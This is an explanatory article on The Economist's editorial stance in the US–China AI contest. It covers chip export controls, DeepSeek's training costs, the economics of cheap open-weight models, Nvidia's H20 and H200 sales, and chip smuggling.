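# The Economist on the US–China AI race, DeepSeek and open-weight models

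## The Economist's editorials and the contest they address

The Economist, a London-based weekly newspaper, has argued since January 2025 for a mixed policy in the contest between America and China over artificial intelligence (AI). It wants America to keep its best AI chips from China. It welcomes cheap competition from Chinese AI companies, arguing that low prices make the technology useful to more people. It also wants governments to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, such as expert help for a bioterrorist, and let the rest of the technology spread.

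The Economist defended the chip ban in an editorial that Al Majalla reprinted as *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*. Within days of that editorial, it also welcomed competition from cheap models in *Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners*. Its worry about dangerous capabilities grew in 2026, after the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. The Economist set out its proposals for dealing with such models in *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists* (2026) and *America should not imprison frontier AI*.

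A chip ban restrains trade, and cheap foreign competition is what free traders hope to get from trade. The Economist's character as a newspaper partly explains this combination.

### Who speaks in The Economist

The Economist's editorials, which it calls leaders, are unsigned and state the view of the paper as a whole. On a page about its practices, The Economist explains that it debates leaders in weekly meetings open to all editorial staff, that its journalists often work on articles together, and that editors heavily rework some of them. Many articles therefore come from what the paper calls its "hive mind" and have no single author.

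News articles carry no byline either, which makes them easy to mistake for leaders. They report and analyse, but the paper does not claim they are neutral. It describes its stories as a blend of news and analysis "incorporating The Economist's perspective". Leaders usually give advice, and news articles usually do not. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, a report from July 2026, gives prices, usage figures and the opinion of an executive at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, but makes no recommendations, whereas a leader on the same subject would have told a government what to do.

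Guest essays in The Economist express their writers' views, not the paper's. They run in a section named By Invitation, nearly always under the names of outsiders. In The Economist's newsletter *Vladimir Putin is losing his grip on Russia* (2026), the section's editor listed among the year's contributors the president of Argentina, the prime minister of Spain and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who are unlikely to share an editorial line. The paper has printed guests on both sides of the debate over whether AI models should be open. *Open- or Closed-source for AI?*, a thread on a programmers' forum, quotes the headlines "Keep the code behind AI open, say two entrepreneurs" and "Not all AI models should be freely available, argues a legal scholar".

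Zanny Minton Beddoes has been editor-in-chief of The Economist since February 2015, according to the paper's own page. She joined in 1994 after two years as an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and was business affairs editor before her appointment. She is the 17th editor and the first woman in the role, according to Poynter's *Zanny Minton Beddoes named editor of The Economist*. Editors informally serve ten years, but the board asked her to stay for two more, according to *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026). She was still editor in June 2026, when *The Economist names Howard its US editor* (Roush, 2026) quoted her announcing a colleague's promotion.

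As editor, Minton Beddoes answers for what The Economist publishes and shapes its direction. Tani reports that she has tried to steer it away from the political left and has worried in meetings about losing Republican readers in America. It is therefore fair to write that The Economist under Minton Beddoes supports chip controls, but not that she wrote the leader in question or personally holds every view in it. Only words she speaks or signs can be attributed to her alone, and there are more of these now that the paper puts its journalists on video. Geoffrey Crowther, who edited the paper from 1938 to 1956, thought that anonymity kept the editor "not the master but the servant of something far greater than himself".

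The Economist disclosed in *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, an article critical of the government, that Anthropic sponsors its "Insider" video shows. The sponsorship matters most where the paper takes Anthropic's side. It is less of a concern for the argument about cheap competition, because welcoming low-cost Chinese rivals does not help Anthropic's business.

James Wilson, a hatmaker from Scotland, founded The Economist in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, which made bread expensive in Britain by taxing imported grain. According to The Economist's *About us*, the paper has never given up its belief in free trade and minimal government interference. Given that history, it is not surprising that the paper welcomed a cheap Chinese model as a gain for consumers, much as Wilson would have welcomed cheap foreign wheat.

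The same outlook leaves room for exceptions. The Economist believes government should take power and wealth from individuals only when it has "an excellent reason", and it thinks the military uses of AI are one. Its January 2025 editorial compared the best chips to parts for nuclear weapons, which America would never ship to an adversary even if the adversary could find them elsewhere. Whether chips really resemble nuclear parts is a question of fact that liberal principles cannot settle. The paper's liberalism is also not especially doctrinaire. In an essay on its own history, The Economist recalls having borrowed both from liberals who trusted the state to organise things and from followers of Friedrich Hayek, who did not.

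### Chips, models and weights

The AI models in this dispute are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model contains an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which determine the text it produces in response to what a user types.

Training sets those numbers. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) describes thousands of chips working for months through billions of documents until the model can predict which word should follow another. When the trained model is run, chips apply the finished weights to each question and produce an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. Developers measure use in tokens and usually charge by the million.

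Both jobs consume compute, the industry's word for computing power. It comes mainly from specialised chips that do vast numbers of calculations at once, and the American firm Nvidia sells the most sought-after ones. Training is a large bill that a developer pays before it has a customer, while the cost of running a model rises with every query. It rises faster for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A country short of chips therefore has trouble twice over, first in building a strong model and then in serving it to many people. (The most capable models at any given time are known as frontier models.)

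Suppose that a hospital in Jakarta wants AI to summarise its patients' records. It could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of such a model. The hospital would install GLM-5.2 on servers it owns or rents, and could train the model further on its own notes. Z.ai would never see the records and could not switch the model off.

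The hospital could instead subscribe to Anthropic's Fable, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. Fable is a closed model, so users can reach it only through a service that Anthropic or a partner runs. The hospital would send its records to somebody else's data centre, receive the summaries back and pay for the tokens. It would get a more capable model and need no chips of its own, but it could use that model only while Anthropic and the American government allowed it. In June 2026 Fable became unavailable worldwide for three weeks, after a hurried government attempt to keep it from foreigners.

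Many users of open-weight models pay a cloud company to run the weights instead of downloading them. Almost any cloud company can offer this service, so the developer has to compete with other companies selling its own model. The Economist found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. A model can also go from closed to open-weight. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16th 2026, customers could use it only as a service, but the company promised to publish the weights later that month.

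A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have copied. This protects the hospital in Jakarta from being cut off, but it would also protect a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, adds that others can retrain an open-weight model to get round its built-in safeguards.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", and The Economist has not always distinguished between them. In January 2025 it called DeepSeek's work open-source. The work did not meet the stricter definition, because DeepSeek let anyone reuse its R1 model under a permissive licence but did not release the training data, according to a news report that the political blog Moon of Alabama (2025) reproduced. By the summer of 2026 The Economist was using "open-weight".

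Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation. They ask a rival's model a great many questions and train their own model on the answers, without needing the rival's weights. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this, and by July 2026, The Economist noted, the American companies were cracking down on it.

### The chip controls and DeepSeek

America began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 because Joe Biden's administration feared that AI could give the Chinese Communist Party military supremacy. Its export controls covered the best chips for training AI and many of the machines that China would need to make substitutes. (Donald Trump later relaxed them, letting Nvidia sell China its H20 chip and then the stronger H200 in return for a cut of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China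 endangers US AI leadership*.) DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of an investment firm, had to work within the controls. It apparently trained its V3 model on 2,000 second-rate chips. Meta had used 16,000 first-class chips to train a model that V3 beat on some rankings. DeepSeek's owner put the cost of V3 at under $6m, against tens of millions for an American equivalent. On January 20th 2025, the day of Mr Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model designed to compete with OpenAI's best. Acemoglu (2025) connects the release with the fall in Nvidia's share price a week later.

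The Economist links the chip controls to the cheap models. It says DeepSeek sought efficiency because it could not buy the best chips, and even reprogrammed its existing chips to get more out of them. If that is right, a policy the paper supports helped to produce the competition it celebrates, so neither argument can be judged entirely on its own. That does not make the two positions inconsistent, since a chip ban could hold China back overall and still push its engineers to be more efficient.

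### The main pieces

The Nightly, an Australian newspaper, and the magazine Al Majalla reprint many of these articles without The Economist's section headings, and The Nightly often also changes the headline. Below, "leader" alone means that The Economist's own heading or web address confirms the label. "By its form" means that the label is judged from the writing, since a leader recommends a policy in the paper's own voice and a report does not. The date of the second piece comes from *Fareed's Global Briefing, January 31 2025* (2025), a CNN newsletter that quoted it as a piece from that week.

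- **Late January 2025.** *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*, on chip controls and other countries' access to American AI. Leader, by its form.
- **Last week of January 2025.** *Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners*, on DeepSeek and cheap competition. Leader, by its form.
- **April 16th 2026.** The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), on safety after Mythos and the eventual need to co-operate with China. Leader.
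- **May 7th 2026.** *The world must stop AI from empowering bioterrorists*, on biological weapons. Leader.
- **June 18th 2026.** The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026), on Washington as gatekeeper to frontier models and compute. Leader, and that week's cover.
- **About June 30th 2026.** The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, on the dispute over access to American models. Report, by its form.
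- **Early July 2026.** *America should not imprison frontier AI*, on staggered release and Chinese open-weight models. Leader, by its form.
- **Mid-July 2026.** The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence*, with advice for countries other than America and China. Leader, by its form; The Nightly labelled it opinion.
- **Late July 2026.** *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, on prices and the spread of open-weight models. Report, by its form.

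## DeepSeek and the case for cheap competition

The leader that defended the chip ban also contains The Economist's main economic argument. In January 2025 The Economist thought that the one-off cost of training a model was falling while the cost of answering each query was rising. As evidence that training was getting cheaper, it cited V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,000 chips for under $6m, compared with the 16,000 chips Meta used. Queries were becoming more expensive because the industry was moving to reasoning models, which use more electricity.

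Web search works the other way round, as The Economist explained in the text that Al Majalla reprinted. A rival to Google would need an enormous investment and the capacity to bear huge losses, but each search costs next to nothing. The firm with the most users can spread its investment over the most searches, so it is the cheapest as well as the biggest. Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, widen the lead until the winner takes all. With cheap training and dear queries, size helps much less. The Economist therefore expected models to multiply, especially as many countries were desperate to have their own. (It allowed that a leap to superintelligence might bring winner-takes-all back.)

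A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. To break even, a developer must charge its average cost:

average cost = training cost ÷ volume + cost per query

The figures in this table are illustrative. They give the average cost per million tokens for a small firm and a large one.

| | Firm serving 1 trillion tokens | Firm serving 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs $60m, queries cost $1 per million tokens | $61 | $7 |
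| Training costs $6m, queries cost $10 per million tokens | $16 | $10.60 |

When training costs $60m, the small firm has to charge almost nine times as much as the large one and will not last long. When training costs $6m, it has to charge about one and a half times as much, a gap it might overcome with a product that suits, say, lawyers particularly well. But the large firm's cost has risen from $7 to $10.60. Breaking a monopoly therefore doesn't necessarily make AI cheap, and users gain only if the monopolist would have charged them a good deal more than its $7 cost.

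The Economist's forecast of proliferation was right. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They counted 85 model creators in December 2025, up from 43 in January, while the number of firms selling access to models rose from 27 to 90. The most popular model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Cheap training may not be the whole reason, because the lead will change often if each new model beats the last, even if training is expensive.

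### What the $6m paid for

DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576m covers much less than the full cost of building the company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788m hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, which are less powerful than the H100s Meta used, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The rent is notional because DeepSeek used its own cluster.

The company also says the total excludes its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which engineers change one part of a design at a time to learn what it contributes. The total does not cover the development of R1 either, although DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning. According to The Economist's briefing *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* (2025), DeepSeek could also draw on the "vast reserves of computing power" of High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from.

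The figure is credible, though, as the cost of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that the run should have taken about 2.5m chip-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek reported. The comparison with Meta also holds if both figures cover only the training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Meta's Llama 3.1 at 30.84m chip-hours, which would cost about $62m at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour.

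Most of that elevenfold saving seems to come from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only the relevant part of the model, using 37bn of its 671bn parameters. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405bn parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3.

A company content to follow can read DeepSeek's papers or start from its free weights, and skip most of the experiments that DeepSeek paid for, so $6m is a useful guide to its cost of entering the market. The figure is badly misleading for a company that wants to lead, because that company has to run the experiments itself. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4bn in its first funding round, more than a thousand times the cost of V3's training run. The Economist's argument holds up for the "good enough" models it was about, but it is not evidence that frontier models had become cheap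 to build.

### The charge of copying

Schuman (2025) reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI was investigating a less flattering explanation for DeepSeek's success, namely that DeepSeek had trained its chatbot using ChatGPT, which would be a case of distillation. Critics also noted that DeepSeek's model appeared to identify itself as ChatGPT. UnHerd (2025) maintained that there was a reasonable explanation for this. There may well be, since the web is full of text generated by ChatGPT, and a model could pick up the name without anybody copying on purpose.

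The Economist replied that R1 was a "ground-breaking innovation" even if the charge was true, and that the ease with which DeepSeek had found savings suggested there were many more to find. This is a sound defence of DeepSeek's engineering. Distillation might help explain why V3's answers were so good, but DeepSeek could not have got the model's design, which uses only a fraction of the model for each token, by putting questions to ChatGPT.

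The reply does not address a harder problem. *Why Chinese AI has stunned the world* quotes Sam Altman, the boss of OpenAI, complaining after V3 came out that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". If some models are cheap partly because another lab paid to develop an expensive one, competition that destroys that lab's profits also threatens the supply of models to learn from. Generic drugs pose the same difficulty, since they benefit patients for as long as someone is still inventing drugs. The Economist did not discuss this problem in January 2025, and its July 2026 report gave the dispute a single sentence. How much the problem matters depends on how far Chinese labs rely on copying, which cannot be determined from a chatbot getting its own name wrong.

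### Rents, users and the Jevons paradox

*Consumers, government and even Apple will be winners* appeared after the market fall of January 27th 2025, when investors wiped around a trillion dollars off America's listed tech firms, including $600bn off Nvidia. Investors had been betting that a few firms would earn "vast monopoly-like rents", meaning profits far above what a firm needs to stay in business. A follower that can match the leaders for a fraction of the cost undermines that bet, because customers can go elsewhere.

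The Economist argued that users keep the gains that AI producers lose. It gave the example of a plan by Sir Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, to raise productivity with AI, which has a better chance of working if Britain doesn't have to pay most of the gains to Microsoft in fees. Apple, which had not spent billions on building models, could choose the best of everybody else's, and smaller labs such as France's Mistral could try DeepSeek's methods.

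Because of the Jevons paradox, The Economist did not expect cheap AI to shrink the industry. The English economist William Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased demand for coal, as Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts. An engine that burns less coal per job is worth using for many more jobs. The Economist argued that, similarly, a model like DeepSeek's, with computing costs of $1 per million tokens, has vastly more possible uses than Anthropic's at $15.

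The leader's forecast circulated in two versions, the second much bolder than the first. Efficiency gains were likely to bring "greater use of AI" in the version that Fareed's Global Briefing quoted, and unlikely to bring "less spending on AI overall" in the one that The Nightly reprinted. If the price falls from $15 to $1, use grows as soon as customers buy one extra token, but spending falls unless they buy at least 15 times as many.

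Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) states that a price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity is greater than one. Suppose it is 1.1 at every price. Cutting the price from $15 to $1 would then multiply use by about 20 and spending by 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.8, use would still grow almost ninefold, but spending would fall by about 40%.

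Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from daily differences in what rival hosts charged for the same model, and got a figure just above one. Some of that response presumably came from customers switching hosts rather than using more AI, and the researchers doubt that the paradox operates across the whole market in the short run. Coinbase's experience fits their doubts. The cryptocurrency exchange's boss said in June 2026 that it had halved its AI spending by moving employees to Chinese models, according to Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

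Over a longer period, use of OpenRouter rose thirtyfold, from 7 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 to 210 trillion in a week of November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Cheap tokens may have encouraged this by making it affordable to build agents that call on a model many times to finish one job.

Spending rose as well, at least in 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that businesses' annual spending on this kind of access grew from $3.5bn to $8.4bn in about six months. But models were also improving, which alone would have increased sales. The price of matching the best model of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, apparently because they kept switching to better models. The Economist was right that cheap AI would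 not shrink the industry, but the Jevons paradox may explain only part of the growth.

### Can anyone afford to give models away?

Users benefit from free models only as long as somebody is willing to pay to train them. In June 2025 The Economist's *Why China is giving away its technology for free* attributed the practice largely to the fact that China was behind. Chinese companies and their government saw open models as the quickest way to narrow the gap with America, and many firms hoped that transparency would make foreigners trust their products. That trust was slow to come, and an executive at a global software firm told the newspaper that many clients outside China would not use Chinese AI tools.

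Giving away the weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that public weights let other organisations run K3 on their own hardware, so the model can be used much more widely than Moonshot's chips alone would allow.

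However, the other organisations may then keep the customers' money. By January 2026 The Economist doubted that the business could be profitable. It reported in *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* that ChatGPT had earned $1.7bn through Apple's App Store in a year, while the ten most popular Chinese chatbots had earned $500,000 between them. MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, lost $512m on sales of $53m in the first nine months of 2025.

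The home market was small and crowded, with more than 500 models on offer. Large Western companies that adopted a Chinese model tended to run it on their own infrastructure, which kept them safe but earned the developer nothing. The Economist predicted a shake-out among the start-ups, while giants such as Alibaba could use AI to improve their other businesses.

Revenue then grew faster than that article might suggest. Trivium China's *Chinese AI labs see fast growth, still far behind US* (2026) cites a report that Moonshot took in more revenue in February 2026 than in all of 2025. But in August BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, still described the profitability of China's AI industry as weak, because a strategy of publishing open models relies largely on future income. Investors were also unsure what these companies were worth. Z.ai, which had revenue of $106m in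 2025, at times had a market value of more than $127bn, until the launch of K3 cut its share price by 40% in two days.

Moonshot appears to be trying to make money from K3. It charges $15 per million tokens of output, against $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Gordon. That is expensive by Chinese standards but well below the $50 Anthropic charges for Fable. Moonshot also requires large-scale users to buy a commercial licence, as *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports. Customers did not seem to mind the price. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Kimi had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after the launch, three times as many as the week before.

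Gordon notes that Chinese companies are willing to sacrifice profit margins to win market share, which invites the suspicion that they will raise prices once they have it. They would struggle to do that with a model whose licence lets anyone host it. If DeepSeek doubled its price for V4 Flash, customers would go to the cloud companies that already undercut it. But DeepSeek could keep its next model closed or attach a licence like K3's, so users can be more confident of keeping the cheap models they have than of getting new ones free.

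### Who uses the cheap models, and who gets the money

The price gap is wide even after allowing for how models work. A price per token can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job. Artificial Analysis, a research firm, avoids this by measuring what models cost per task in its own battery of tests. In July 2026, The Economist reported, DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 per task, K3 cost $0.95 and Fable cost $2.75. (An average cost does not include the expense of putting a wrong answer right, which may be considerable in legal or medical work.)

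Developers on OpenRouter have responded to prices like these. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese open-weight models' share of the marketplace's weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The Economist reports that the top Chinese labs drew level with the top American ones in May 2026. In June, use of American models grew by two-thirds and use of Chinese models tripled. By late November, six of the nine most popular models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones.

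OpenRouter is a small and peculiar window on the market, however. Nagle and Yue (2025) put it at just under 1% of all the business of running models for customers. Yicai Global lists what it leaves out:

- access that customers buy directly from a developer
- cloud platforms
- models that companies run on their own premises
- consumer apps and web products.

Because of these gaps, OpenRouter's data miss a lot of Chinese use and a lot of American business, as big companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI or through a large cloud company. BOFIT reports that a Chinese official put the consumption of Chinese models at about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day in November for all models. Its customers also probably care more about price than most, because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

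Other measures of how far Chinese models have spread differ widely. Survey figures from Menlo Ventures, which The Economist cited in January 2026, put them at only about 10% of open-model use at American enterprises. According to Gordon, they accounted for 57% of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter in one week that July. Adoption surely grew in between, but much of the difference must come from who is in each sample.

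Some well-known companies have started using Chinese models. DoorDash, a food-delivery firm, uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in coding, and Airbnb uses a few open Chinese models through American providers.

Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 list one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, at 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, eight times as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that writing software was the biggest category of spending on the marketplace in November, and that Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money spent in that category. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

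The Economist offered a reason for the premium in *China is having another AI moment* (2026). It wrote that Chinese models often excel where answers are clearly right or wrong, but tend to do poorly on open-ended problems and those that need sustained judgment (quoted in Lopez, *China vs US on AI*, 2026). Companies can therefore send routine work to a cheap model and pay Anthropic or OpenAI for the rest. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

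The remaining 5% could still be a very good business. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article, reports that investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each in July 2026, but warns that Chinese competition could turn frontier AI into a low-margin trade. Investors believed that the rents which The Economist, in January 2025, had expected to vanish had survived 18 months of cheap competition. K3's launch shook that confidence, and Nvidia lost almost $600bn in value, about as much as it had lost over DeepSeek.

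## Why the paper would keep advanced chips from China

When The Economist defended the chip ban in January 2025, it noted that even Joe Biden's administration, which had imposed the ban, admitted that it had failed to contain Chinese AI. The paper wanted to keep it anyway. Its argument, in the leader that Al Majalla reprinted, runs as follows:

1. In the worst case, AI could be as deadly as nuclear weapons.
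2. If China stays close to the frontier, it could be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That might bring it more than a military advantage, because the winner could then take the whole market too.
3. Chinese AI would be stronger still if China regained easy access to the best chips.
4. America should therefore keep the ban, even though China can partly get round it.

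The ban does not have to stop every chip for this argument to work. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first if it can buy any chip, and a 15% chance under a leaky ban. The ban would have failed to contain China, but it would have cut the risk by five percentage points. That reduction is worth far more than Nvidia's lost sales if losing the race would be a disaster on the scale of nuclear war, but not if AI turns out to be more like ordinary office software.

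The Economist's comparison of chips to parts for nuclear weapons conveys these stakes better than it describes the goods. Warhead parts have few other uses, while the same Nvidia chip can help to plan an air strike or summarise a patient's records, so withholding chips has drawbacks that withholding warhead parts does not. The comparison is also little help in deciding which chips to ban. Nobody sells an adversary slightly inferior warhead parts, but the ban covered only the best chips, and much of the argument in Washington since then has been about the next best.

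### Third countries and the diffusion rule

The Economist thought it even more important to pare back the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued days before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three tiers, according to the paper's May 2025 report *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Britain, Japan and 16 other trusted countries faced no restrictions. About 120 countries, including India and Singapore, would get quotas, and China and Russia would get nothing. American cloud companies could not offer Chinese customers services that ran on restricted chips.

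The rule was meant to draw other countries into America's AI ecosystem. The tech industry objected that red tape would drive them out, an argument The Economist thought became more credible with every Chinese advance. Nvidia privately warned that the rule could push allies towards Huawei, the Chinese telecoms giant that also designs AI chips, according to The Economist's *Nvidia is fighting off two threats*.

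Chinese progress in AI made the ban on selling chips to China look more urgent to The Economist, and the pressure on other countries look more foolish. The ban works as long as China cannot make or buy something as good. Pressure on Indonesia, however, depends on its having no alternative, and by January 2025 it could download DeepSeek's models. The paper also feared that if Chinese AI spread around the world, the Communist Party would gain political influence at least as worrying as TikTok's. Annoying India would make that spread more likely.

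This division is less neat in practice, because the diffusion rule was also meant to stop China from getting round the ban through other countries. One such route is Johor, in southern Malaysia, where data-centre capacity, including unfinished and planned sites, grew from 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has rented capacity there. Renting lets Chinese firms use chips they cannot import, so Malaysia is both a country for America to win over and a way round the ban. A narrower rule might have let Malaysians buy chips freely while requiring checks on who rented them, but The Economist's leader did not go into such detail.

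The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, before it took effect. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) mentions the wider reversal of chip restrictions under way at the time. In July the president ordered officials to promote exports of American AI instead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is critical of the controls, considers this only a small departure from the old approach, and Washington did return to restrictions in June 2026, when it tried to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners.

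### The H20, the H200 and the plan to keep China hooked

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit America's rules. The performance of an AI chip depends mostly on how fast it processes data and how fast it moves data to and from memory. In October 2022 America barred chips that exceeded limits on both measures, so Nvidia made the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, to stay just under the limits. A year later America barred any chip with too much processing power, whatever its memory speed, and Nvidia brought out the H20.

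In April 2025 the Trump administration in effect banned the H20 as well. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's boss, lobbied against the ban, and in July the company said it could resume sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported. In August the president confirmed a deal that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.

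The Economist opposed the reversal, arguing in a leader of July 31st 2025 that America was easing its controls at exactly the wrong time. In *Trump Wants to Command Bosses Like Xi. He Is Failing* (2025), which Mint reprinted, the paper said it was among those who believed that cutting off the H20 would slow China just enough for America to secure an insurmountable lead. This position was stricter than in January, when the paper had spoken of "the very best chips"; Lutnick dismissed the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best.

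On December 8th 2025 the president approved sales of a much better chip, the H200, in exchange for a 25% cut. The Economist's report on the decision, *The Nvidia way* (2025), compared the H200 with its rivals. In July the paper's business column, *Move over, Tim Cook. Jensen Huang is America Inc's new China envoy* (2025), had already noted that Huawei was offering chips more powerful than the H20.

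| Chip | Power, counting the H20 as 1 | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | Best chip Nvidia had been able to sell to China |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | More than 1, less than the H200 | Huawei's leading chip |
| Nvidia H200 | More than 6 | Newly approved for China |
| Nvidia Blackwell | More than the H200 | Still off limits |

The Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, did not expect Huawei to match Nvidia's H200 chip until late 2027. The number of chips matters as much as their quality, because a developer can link many weaker chips to train a top model. Chris McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Huawei could produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's annual output of computing power, and that the gap was widening. He estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3m H200s in 2026, the country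 would add at least three times as much computing power that year as it otherwise could.

The Economist's headline called the president's plan "flawed". Getting China hooked on American technology requires China's consent, and its regulators were already urging companies to avoid Nvidia. Huang admitted he had "no clue" whether they would allow the H200 in. Rhodium Group, a research firm, had seen the same problem in the H20 deal, because keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's mission to end that dependence.

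The doubts were justified. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s arrived in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4bn-worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on October 25th. In November it said that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

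By then around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each H200 is more than six times as powerful as an H20, so together they had the computing power of at least 3.6m H20s. The Economist was right that Beijing might not accept the chips. But the more firmly Beijing refuses, the less the sales threaten American security, since chips in storage do nothing for Chinese AI.

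### What leaks through

The Economist reported in May 2025 that dealers smuggled chips by passing them through several countries and front companies, doctoring export papers and mislabelling goods. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think-tank, estimated that smuggled American chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024. Perfect enforcement might therefore have reduced that capacity by anywhere from a tenth to a half, a range too wide to show whether the ban was failing badly or almost completely.

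Prices suggest that many chips still reach China despite the ban. An industry executive told the paper that banned Nvidia chips sold through intermediaries at a markup of 30-50%. That is steep, but buyers would presumably pay much more if the chips were hard to get.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had one export-control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia and faced a 12% budget cut. An executive at a server manufacturer said that properly checking every end user was "practically impossible". The Economist concluded that to stay ahead, America would have to "innovate faster, rather than clamp down harder".

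That seems at odds with the paper's call, two months later, to withhold the H20. The best way to reconcile the two is to compare how hard each policy is to carry out. America lacks the inspectors to police every data centre in Johor, but it can simply refuse Nvidia a licence. Even if smuggling continues, that refusal would stop the same buyers from getting far more chips through open sales.

Evidence of smuggling mounted in 2026. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that in March the Justice Department charged three men connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server-maker and Nvidia customer. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* puts the value of the hardware they allegedly smuggled to China at $2.5bn. If prosecutors are right, that hardware was worth slightly more than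 all the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in its autumn quarter.

On December 3rd Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but gives little indication of its scale.

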